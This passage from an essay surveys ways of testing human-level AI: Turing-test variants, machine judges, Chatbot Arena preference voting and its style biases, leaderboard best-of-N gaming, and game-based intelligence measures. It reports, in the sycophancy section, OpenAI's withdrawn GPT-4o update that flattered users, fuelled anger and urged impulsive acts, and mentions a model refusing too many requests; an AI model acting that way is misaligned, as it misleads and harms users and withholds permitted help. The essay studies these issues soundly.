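Kabbach traces this difficulty to judges reporting what feels normal to them, which depends on where and when they live. Human contestants add to the problem by behaving as they think a normal person should. The results would mean something only if judges and contestants shared roughly the same idea of normality, and Kabbach thinks nobody can guarantee this when the judge may ask anything. He also thinks models like ChatGPT are unlikely to pass, because their makers aim for exceptional performance and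 have little use for a machine that makes ordinary mistakes. However, a persona prompt of a few sentences was enough to overcome that obstacle. The objection therefore still fully applies with average judges, because the machine has to match a particular public's idea of a normal person.

### Finding the best judges first

If judges differ so much, one could test them before testing the machines. Michal Lewandowski and colleagues propose this in a paper on their "Turing Game" in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They complain that all earlier work they know of assumes an average judge. In their game, the experimenters first identify people who are good at telling humans from machines, then measure how the machines fare against those people.

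Their game, which anyone can play online, puts two people and a chatbot in one conversation, with the people as judges. Each person tries to work out which of the other two is the machine. The people win only if both are right, so random guessing would win a quarter of the time. Players may talk for as long as they like, and some games have lasted 25 minutes.

Of the games that ended in a clear win or loss, people won 76% and machines 24%. The 76% somewhat overstates how well people did, because a human player gave up in about a quarter of all games. To rank the players, the team compares each one's wins with losses over roughly the last hundred games, adding 11 to both totals so that a newcomer with two lucky wins doesn't immediately rank at the top. The team then gives better players more weight when rating the chatbots. This lowered the score of a bot called AllTalker from 24.7% to 11.7%,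 although the bot itself had not changed.

Extra time appears to matter less than skill. Players' success rate rose to about 80% after two or three minutes, or 15 to 20 messages, and then levelled off. But players chose when to vote, so the longer games may have been the harder ones, and extra time could still help after three minutes.

It is less clear what the best players are good at. They earned their rank by beating three chatbots, and may have learnt those chatbots' habits. They also depend on a partner who is recognisably human. The speech experiment in *Human or Machine?* gives some idea of where the skill comes from. Its 397 participants listened to recorded conversations, typically 20 to 60 seconds long, and judged whether one of the speakers was a machine. Those most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, and those least familiar 64%. Younger people did better than older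 ones, while sex and level of education made almost no difference.

Education would probably help judges assess how well someone reasons, but a clip of under a minute contains little reasoning to assess. Experience with machines helps judges recognise how machines talk. Choosing judges by their record therefore reduces false passes, because they will soon recognise a program like ELIZA. It does not help the alien engineer, whom the most skilful judges will catch first.

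### Two hours with an expert

The most demanding versions of the test were designed to settle forecasts. Since July 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus has asked *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means at least two hours of conversation. "Informed" means that all the judges and human contestants have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the machine while the human contestants do their best to show that they are human. The combined estimate of 175 forecasters has stood at May 2029.

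The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and the winner chooses the charity that gets the money. The rules, which Kurzweil published as *A Wager on the Turing Test*, leave the detailed procedure to a committee whose main duties include preventing cheating. Each of three judges interviews four contestants, a machine and three people, for two hours each. The machine has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

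| | Judges | Length | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 forecast | "Average" | 5 minutes | Judges right no more than 70% of the time |
| Turing Game | Players, weighted by their record | No limit | None fixed |
| Metaculus | Experts on AI; number not fixed | At least 2 hours | Half the judges rate the machine more human than at least a fifth of the people |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Three | 2 hours per contestant | Two judges convinced, and a median rank no lower than two of the three people |

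The Metaculus test has strict judges but a lenient pass mark. If a machine competed with five people and no one could tell it from them, each judge would have a one in six chance of ranking it last. About 83% of judges would then put it above at least one person, and it needs only 50%. A machine could therefore pass even if half of the judges, three times as many as chance would produce, correctly ranked it as the least human of the six. The bet, by contrast, could fail a machine that really was indistinguishable from people. With only three judges, the machine could easily rank below two of the human contestants by bad luck, and Kapor would win.

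Expert judges answer part of the objection. A program with a convincing conversational style but little else is unlikely to get through two hours of questions from someone who knows where such programs fail. The Metaculus rules also remove the advantage that GPT-4.5's persona prompt gave it over uncoached human contestants, because the human contestants under those rules are experts too and know what the judges are listening for.

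An expert is also likely to ask more about reasoning and less about everyday matters such as the weekend. These questions may reveal more about ability, but the expert is still deciding whether the contestant is human and will use any evidence that helps. A machine that is better than people at mathematics would still have to hide this, for two hours, from someone looking for it. Kapor, arguing his side of the bet in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), wrote that a machine would have to communicate through text at least as competently as a person. But under the rules he agreed to, judges rank contestants by how human they seem, which rewards competence only up to the human level.

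### Two studies of machine judges

A machine could also replace the human judge. It does not get bored, and with enough examples of human and machine answers, it comes closer than any person to the ideal judge defined by probability theory. Two recent studies compared machine judges with people, and their results seem to contradict each other.

In the speech experiment, Xiang Li, Jiabao Gao and colleagues gave their recordings to nine AI models that can process sound. The models were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for the people. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%.

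The models' average of 45% is lower than a coin toss would score, mostly because of the mixture of recordings. The test set held 142 conversations between people, 144 between a person and a machine, and 144 that the team had produced with text-to-speech software. A judge who answered "human" every time would therefore score 33%, and several of the models came close to doing this. OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model recognised 96% of the human conversations, 27% of those with a machine, and fewer than 1% of the synthetic ones. If human and machine recordings count equally, the people average 72% and the nine models 49%, which means the models were guessing, mostly with a bias towards "human".

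Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. According to the Russian news site SecurityLab, 1,916 people and 10 algorithms judged answers from 636 volunteers and 37 AI models in 72,191 tests. The six tasks included conversation, photo captions, word associations and the path a viewer's eyes take across a picture.

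The human judges did poorly. When reading conversations, they recognised 66% of the human contributions but only 47% of the machines', little better than guessing overall. They judged whole conversations to be human 64% of the time when both speakers were people and 57% of the time when both were machines, a difference that could be due to chance. They identified the machine's version of eye movements 50% of the time. The algorithms did better on most tasks. They caught 80% of the artificial eye movements and recognised 79% of the real ones. When judging answers to a task of naming objects in a picture, they caught 72% of the machine answers, against 63% for people.

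The machine judges in Zhang's study were fairly simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples which patterns of wording or sentence structure are typical of each source. Li and Gao asked nine general-purpose models for a verdict without training them for the task. Most people have never trained for it either, but they have listened to other people all their lives, which helps more with voices than with typed text.

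Li and Gao's team made the missing comparison by training one of the nine models, Qwen2.5-Omni, which had scored 42%. They used labelled recordings to teach it to rate a speaker on 18 features, such as rhythm, emotional tone and excessive agreement, and a simple formula turned the ratings into a verdict. The trained judge was right 96% of the time, far more often than the people were. So the studies' results are consistent after all, and machines make good judges when trained on examples of what they must tell apart.

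Such training may not carry over to new kinds of machine. When the team trained the same model by a more standard method, its score rose only to 57%. It recognised 92% of the human conversations but only about 10% of the synthetic ones, a kind absent from its training. The 18-feature judge scored 93% on those, so careful design can overcome the problem, but anyone relying on a trained judge needs to check whether its training included machines similar to the one being tested.

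Neither set of machine judges asked any questions; they graded finished records, as did most of Zhang's human judges. When Zhang and colleagues let people question a person and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo live, through a mobile app, the judges were right in all ten conversations. Their clues included typing speed, message length and the model's stock refusals to answer certain questions. They also asked about family, emotions and personal experience. With another model, Llama 3 70B, whose safety restrictions the team had switched off, the judges were no longer always right. Ten conversations are very few, but they suggest that it matters whether judges can ask questions, as well as who the judges are, and that people use this freedom to find clues that have little to do with reasoning.

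Using a trained machine as the judge changes the objection but does not remove it. The machine has no stereotype of how a young person types, so a persona that fits the stereotype should gain nothing. But like the ideal judge, it responds to any regular difference between people and machines, whether or not the difference concerns ability. A classifier can detect artificial eye movements 80% of the time without measuring how well the machine that produced them sees. Zhang and colleagues also separate ability from resemblance to people, since a model may give a correct answer in a way no person would, or make exactly the mistake a person would make. They found that the usual measures of a model's accuracy were only weakly related to how well it passed for human. This is direct evidence for the objection, from a much larger experiment than any of the live imitation games with controlled conditions.

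### Replacing the judge and the human contestant

*Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) gives the fullest argument for machine judges, and predates both studies. Hernández-Orallo argues that people are poor judges partly because they more readily credit others with minds the more similar those others are to themselves. Selection and training can produce better human judges, as Lewandowski's team does, but he expects attention, motivation and ability to limit how good they can become, and argues that machines can keep improving.

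Hernández-Orallo bases his proposal on a technique for generating images in which two programs train against each other. One produces pictures and the other tries to tell them from real photographs, and each improves because the other does. For testing, he would keep the second program and let it choose its questions based on earlier answers. He thinks this freedom is essential for finding out whether a machine understands something, because machines that work differently inside can give the same answers to ordinary questions. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote news articles that people could hardly tell from human ones, but when asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I. A good tester looks for questions like that, near the limit of what the machine can handle.

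The judge doesn't need to be cleverer than the machine it tests, he adds, just as many people who can't play an instrument can recognise a good performer. But it does have to keep learning. A developer could use the same technique to train a model against a fixed judge until the judge could no longer catch it, and passing would then show only that the judge had not kept learning.

If the machine judge still has to say which contestant is human, the test cannot measure anything beyond human ability, a limit Hernández-Orallo calls a ceiling. He therefore proposes a second change, removing the human contestant wherever possible. He argues that a self-driving car should be judged by counting its accidents rather than by how closely it drives like an average person. In this version, which he calls adversarial testing, the tester sets tasks and adjusts their difficulty until the machine succeeds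 about half the time, because the tester learns almost nothing from tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. The machine's result is a position on a scale of difficulty that does not stop at human level. The alien engineer would do well on such a test despite having no experience of human life.

This second change answers the objection by giving up the imitation game. It also creates what Hernández-Orallo calls the cognitive-judge problem. Someone, or something, has to set each task and check the answer, and the effort this takes varies enormously. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and anyone can see whether a robot has got out of a maze. But a translation of a poem is hard to check, and no formula does it well. He concedes that few people had adopted the alternative tests proposed since 2000, and that developers still relied on human verdicts to evaluate conversational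 programs. For tasks like translating a poem, the usual method is to show people two attempts and ask which one they like better.

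## Tests in which judges choose the answer they prefer

In a *preference vote*, a judge picks the better of two answers without having to guess who wrote them. A machine no longer gains by hiding what it can do, because the instant, correct sum that would expose it in Turing's game wins the vote. The alien engineer can also submit its footbridge design without knowing what weekends are for.

### The Strong Turing Test

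In February 2024 Julian Schrittwieser, who helped build DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero, proposed a test of this kind, the Strong Turing Test. To pass, a machine must give answers that judges prefer to a human expert's on any task that fits into a chat. In a harder version, it competes with a panel of experts.

A false pass is unlikely because the test covers "any task". A program with little more than a pleasant manner would have to outdo a tax lawyer on tax law and a number theorist on number theory. But the test demands more than human-level AI. No person could pass it, because nobody beats the specialists in every field, and a panel can pool its knowledge and catch its members' mistakes. A machine that beat the panel at everything except poetry would fail, even though it would meet the *Nature* Comment's definition of general intelligence, which is the ability to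 do almost every cognitive task that a human can. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of human-level ability, but failing would be very weak evidence against it.

Human preferences also enter these tests through the judge. If the task is a proof the judge can check, the better answer is the correct one, but a wedding speech can only be judged by whether the judge likes it. Most questions fall somewhere in between, so the judge checks what can be checked and otherwise goes by how the answer reads. Millions of votes on deployed chatbots show how much the way an answer reads matters, although those votes compare machines only with each other.

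### Blind votes on chatbots

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) in 2023. A visitor types any question, and two language models answer with their names hidden. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one model, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then sees the names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked visitors to compare answers because they could not hold so many different people to one marking scheme.

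The site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each language model gets a score R, and the chance that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. With a lead of 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so voters prefer A 64% of the time. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable, so it can rank two models that voters have never compared directly, provided that a chain of shared opponents connects them. Adding 500 points to every score would change no prediction, so a score means nothing on its own. It also has no fixed relation to human level, because no human answers any of the questions, but the Strong Turing Test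 would add a comparison with humans.

To check the voters' judgments, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge 160 battles between OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. The students looked up the facts, which took three to five minutes per battle. Voters agreed with the students in 73% to 83% of cases, and the students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. However, GPT-4-Turbo was so much stronger that judges would often have agreed by chance. If each judge had chosen at random, but picked GPT-4-Turbo as often as they actually did, voters and students would have agreed in about 71% of battles. The actual average was 77%. Voters also detected less of the difference between the models, preferring GPT-4-Turbo to Meta's Llama-2-13B in 81% of battles, compared with 87% to 89% for the students. Chiang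 and colleagues attribute most of the voters' extra disagreement with the students to mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

The results depend on the questions as much as on the voters. Chiang and colleagues took 30 questions from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, a weaker model. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% of those on film recommendations. A vote on film recommendations therefore gives almost no information about a model's reasoning.

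### Length, lists and a cheerful tone

In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, above models that most users thought more capable. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its matchups and found that it had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, and that the rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests.

That August the site's own researchers tried to remove the effect of style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference between two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. They measured the difference in length as a share of the combined length, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as 0.02, while 20 against 40 counts as 0.33. Fitting the formula gives an estimate of how much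 each feature affects the votes, and of each model's strength after adjusting for those effects.

Length had the largest effect, and formatting mattered much less. With both effects removed, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may go too far, because an answer that works through a problem step by step is both longer and more likely to be right. Nobody assigned lengths at random, so the formula can't separate the effect of padding from the effect of explanation.

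Tone also affects votes. Arena's staff later had a Google model sort the replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except the mildly negative. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them. These figures pool all the models, so part of the difference may arise because better models write more cheerfully. Still, the formula predicts a 64% win rate for a lead of 100 points, more than twice the 45-point gap between first and thirtieth place on Arena's general list in late November 2026.

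Voters might reasonably prefer a friendly, well-organised answer if it is also correct, but there is worrying evidence that style can outweigh correctness. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

A rival ranking from early 2026, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, allows a more direct comparison of preference with problem-solving. A version of GPT-5.2 tuned for chat shared first place, while GPT-5.2 set to reason at medium effort came about ten places lower. The ranking also included five Claude models, each with and without long reasoning before answering. Four of the five ranked lower when they reasoned at length. The differences were only a place or two, and most everyday questions don't need long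 reasoning. But reasoning before answering has brought some of the largest recent gains in problem-solving, so the reasoning versions should have placed higher if the ranking measured problem-solving ability.

### Building a model to win votes

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it promoted the model by citing its second place on LMArena. The entry was an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta released. LMArena responded that Meta should have made clear it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the entry's answers in these battles were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The entry dropped to fifth place when the site corrected for length and formatting. LMArena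 then added the standard version, which ranked 32nd.

Score differences in the middle of the list were often small, so the ranks exaggerate the gap between the two versions. Even so, the style correction lowered the tuned entry by only three places, while the standard version was thirty places below it. Length and formatting evidently accounted for only part of what voters liked. As with GPT-4.5 and its persona prompt, a developer greatly improved the result of one underlying model by changing how it addressed people.

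A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking gave large companies an advantage. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the list, and they disclosed this. They analysed two million battles involving 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4. A company could test many variants and publish only the score of the one it chose to release.

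This practice, known as best-of-N, inflates scores even if every variant is equally good. A measured score is the true score plus luck, and the highest of many scores probably includes good luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one of their models, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. They also simulated testing more variants, but report the size of the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

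Arena replied that the simulation reflected an arbitrary choice of spread, and that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. The second point is true but does not answer the charge, because a company that picks the best of many scores is exploiting that margin of error. Arena estimated the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. That estimate is more credible than the simulation, since new votes average out luck. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the site had not addressed the incentive to submit dozens of models and quietly drop the losers. LMArena (2025) published a revised policy that September, under which any company may test several variants in private, and a score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

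A model that has learnt what voters like keeps that advantage even when fresh votes remove the effect of luck. To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained a model three times on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a test made from the site's questions, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. It improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that the result does not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and those from human votes. This makes the objection less persuasive, though a correlation across ordinary models need not hold for one trained on the test's own kind of question. Access to Arena data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI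 had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly published weights had together received less than a third.

### Approval in the moment

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

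As one of its tests before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and tracked their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had a specific test for flattery, and the company released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

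A person who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy hearing that the plan is brave and brilliant, and may click the thumbs-up, but a year later may wish that the chatbot had asked about savings. A preference vote records only the first judgement. OpenAI gives no figures on how many users changed their minds, so it is unknown how often the two judgements differ, and its decision to withdraw the update rested partly on its own idea of what its users should want. But the episode shows that a model can win a preference test with answers that its makers, and at least some of its users, think are bad for the people who receive them.

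People's standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose even when the same person voted on the same pair. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Comparing answers therefore seems to give a more stable measure than judging whether an answer is good enough. This favours tests that, like Schrittwieser's, put the machine's answer next to an expert's.

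### Usefulness and problem-solving in the rankings of 2026

By 2026 Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and annualised revenue of $100 million, according to Arena (2026). ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives separate scores for general conversation and for building web pages in its ranking for 23 to 29 November. Scores from different lists are not comparable, but within each list the formula converts the gap between two scores into a percentage.

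| | General conversation | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 1527 | 1822 |
| Tenth place | 1501 | 1745 |
| Thirtieth place | 1482 | 1637 |
| How often voters would prefer first to tenth | 54% | 61% |
| How often voters would prefer first to thirtieth | 56% | 74% |
| OpenAI models in the top ten | 0 | 4 |

In general conversation, voters could hardly tell the best model from the thirtieth. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which led the list for web pages, scored 1502 in general conversation, one point less than the company's older Claude Opus 4.6. Arena attributes 11 points to heavy private testing, enough to separate third place from tenth. One explanation is that thirty models now answer ordinary questions about equally well, so the votes mostly reflect taste. People who ask for a web page can see whether it works, and their votes separate the models more clearly, although they also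 vote on how the page looks.

Preference votes are designed to measure how well a model has learnt what people want. This is a flaw in a test of general problem-solving ability, and correcting for length and formatting removes only part of it. But it is a merit when the aim is to find the most useful chatbot. A correct answer is of little use to a reader who can't follow it, and someone who prefers a clear list to a dense paragraph is not making a mistake. For that purpose, correcting for style may discard something valuable.

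The defence works best where people can tell whether the answer served them. They can usually judge a recipe, a web page or a polite letter, but often can't judge an answer about a drug interaction or the tax treatment of a pension, and are then likely to vote for the one that sounds most helpful. Judges with the relevant expertise, whether experienced voters or professionals grading real work in their own field, reduce the problem, but there are far fewer of them than people who want answers.

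Arena has moved in the same direction. In July 2026 it added a ranking by factual accuracy alongside its ranking by preference (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026). To judge AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, the site uses signs in people's behaviour, such as whether they download the finished file or ask the agent to try again. One measure counted how often an agent fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that was right the first time got no credit. Arena changed the measure in September (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

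That July it also introduced a ranking with no voters, in which programs trained on millions of past votes predict which answer people would prefer. This makes testing cheap and quick. It also makes explicit the knowledge being tested, because a program that can predict the votes has learnt what people like. A developer with a similar program can train a model to give answers the program predicts people will prefer, without making the model any better at solving problems.

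## The proposal to test machines on every well-specified game

Knowing what voters like does not help a model win at chess, because the rules fix the permitted moves and define checkmate. Chess is a *well-specified game*, a task with moves and scoring that nobody can alter once play has begun, so the winner does not depend on anyone's taste. Many tasks that nobody plays for fun also qualify, such as finding the shortest route through forty cities, where anyone can add up the distances.

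Some critics of the Turing test would instead measure human-level AI by how well machines play well-specified games. In the most ambitious version of this proposal, a machine counts as human-level if it can beat people at every such game, given only the rules and a fair chance to learn.

Testing machines on well-specified games removes the judge. As in a preference vote, a machine then gains nothing by hiding what it can do. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mentions a judge who mistook a real person for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". That knowledge could only have helped in a quiz with fixed answers.

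The proposal still compares machines with people, because a score of 0.7 in an unfamiliar game means little unless we know how people score. But the machine now has to reach people's scores rather than imitate their behaviour, so it can't lose marks by doing better than they do. Requiring it to beat people at every game would be too strict, since two competent players always draw at noughts and crosses, and nobody can expect to guess more than half of a long run of fair coin tosses. A sensible version would require the machine to do at least as well as people at every game, and better where possible.

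### One score for every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the idea its broadest form. They turned their informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An environment is anything that receives a player's actions and sends back observations and numerical rewards, such as a maze, or chess against a particular opponent. The formula is

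Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the player under test.
- μ (mu) is one environment. The sum runs over all the environments that a computer could simulate, a set that Legg and Hutter call E.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. It has an upper limit, which is 1 in the example below.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
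- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10, and intelligence tests mark that as correct. Yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward players who choose the simpler pattern, at least on average.

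They say "on average" because good reasoning sometimes leads to a bad result. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" Each "Yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player is answering "Yes", but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive, so we learn little about a player's intelligence from one environment.

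The formula gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a very low score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because the crude program can learn something in almost any game and Deep Blue can only play chess.

A machine can get a higher total score than people without beating them at every game. Suppose there are only two games, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 2⁻³ and 2⁻⁵.

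| | First game (weight 0.125) | Second game (weight 0.03125) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 |
| Agent B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.116 |
| People | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.078 |

Agent A has the higher total, and so the higher weighted average, because its success in the simple game makes up for its failure in the other one. The total doesn't show that only agent B beats people at both games, which makes B the better candidate if "human-level" means having no important gaps.

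A would also lose its lead if the second game's shortest program were one bit shorter, because the game's weight would double and B would win by 0.144 to 0.125. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more precisely on the *reference machine*, the imaginary computer that runs it. Changing the reference machine alters every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it can still change which agent scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple.

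Hutter himself later proved with Leike, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that permanently stops giving rewards once a player departs from the favoured agent's moves. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". They also call such reference machines unnatural, which is a fair reason to exclude them, but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. The score therefore still depends on someone's choice of machine, even though the formula has no judge.

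Even with an agreed reference machine, environments with a *Kolmogorov complexity* of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, chess would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the best player in history would add practically nothing to their score by playing it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind these weights. A player who has to guess should prefer simple explanations, but it takes a further argument to show that a tester should care more about simple games.

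Legg and Hutter do not know how people would score. Much of the human brain processes sensory information, and they wonder whether people might score lower than some learning programs. Nobody can calculate the answer, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. For the same reason, nobody can build AIXI, Hutter's name for the perfect agent under this definition. Universal intelligence is therefore a definition, and anyone who wants a test has to approximate it.

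### Drawing games at random

To make the formula usable, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, limited the environments to games, which they define as "a rule-based formal system with a variable and quantifiable outcome" that the player can influence. They adapted this from an existing definition, leaving out its requirement that the player feel attached to the outcome.

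They then replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity that a computer can work out:

K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ)

Here l(μ) is the length of the game's description and τ(μ) is the time a computer needs to run it once. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit description that takes 1,024 steps to run has a complexity of 30, and doubling the running time adds 1. The tester draws games at random with probability proportional to 2^(−K) and averages the scores, which avoids adding up infinitely many games. In the two-game example, the tester would draw the first game 80% of the time, so A would average 0.76 and B 0.74. The tester can stop at any point, and the estimate improves the longer the test runs.

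Schaul and colleagues also suggest how to give players a fair chance to learn. Each player gets a fixed amount of time per game, beginning with an unscored learning phase. When the player chooses to end that phase, the game restarts, and only the average result from then on counts. If the test instead rewarded improvement, a player could gain by losing on purpose at first. If it counted every attempt, a player would be reluctant to experiment. If it added up results rather than averaging them, a player could gain by making random moves extremely fast.

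Schaul and colleagues propose drawing the games from a game description language, a notation in which every valid string of symbols defines a game. Existing languages differ a great deal. Defining noughts and crosses takes two pages in the language used for Stanford University's game-playing competitions, but six lines in Ludi, a language for inventing board games. Another language can express only games like Pac-Man. Since the length of a game's description determines how often the game comes up, whoever designs the language also decides what the test measures.

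Schaul and colleagues grant that many random games will be trivial or impossible, but they argue that the interesting games will still decide the ranking, because every competent player wins the trivial ones and nobody wins the impossible ones. They reply to the complaint that simple games count for too much by saying that complex games are far more numerous and together have substantial weight. This is true only up to a point, because all the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula add up to no more than 1, so the total weight of games above a given complexity must approach zero as that complexity rises. Schaul and colleagues partly accept the objection that a narrow language tests narrow skills.

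### Games that nobody announces beforehand

Other researchers start with games that people already play. At Stanford's general game playing competitions, programs receive a game's rules, written in a formal language, only when the game begins. This rules out the kind of preparation that went into Deep Blue and into AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), people have to design AlphaZero's input and output layers for each game, whereas general game players generate them from the rules.

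Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI*, explicitly propose video games as a replacement for the Turing test. They complain that the Turing test gives developers little sense of progress, because a program either has everything it needs to imitate a person or fails dramatically. In their test, a program faces a varied set of unannounced video games. It sees the picture, hears the sound and works the controls as a person would, and has to find out for itself what each game is about and what counts as doing well. Puzzle games require planning, and text adventures require language. They would begin with games for young children and increase the difficulty as machines improve.

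Their standard of human-level performance is an average ranking better than that of half the people who play the same games. This is much weaker than beating people at everything. If a machine and 100 people play ten games, and the machine comes first in six and last in the other four, its average place is 41st. A middling player's is about 51st, so the machine passes.

*Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, a later article in Scientific American, comes closest to the pure form of this proposal. It proposes the Gardner test, named after the columnist Martin Gardner, who wrote about variations on noughts and crosses, including one in which three in a row loses. To pass, a machine must be able to play any strategy game from rules in plain English that it sees only at the start, without breaking a single one. This is stricter than international chess rules, under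 which a player's first illegal move usually leads to a time penalty instead of a loss. The test is strict partly for safety, because a system that follows most of its rules most of the time could do serious damage in finance or war.

| | What the player receives | Which games | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Observations and rewards | Every computable environment, with simple ones counting most | None in the formula |
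| Schaul and colleagues | Observations, rewards and time to learn | A random sample from a description language | None required |
| Lehman and Miikkulainen | Picture, sound and controls | A varied, unannounced set of video games | Average ranking better than half of human players |
| Scientific American | Rules in plain English | Strategy games, old and new | None specified |

### Who chooses the games

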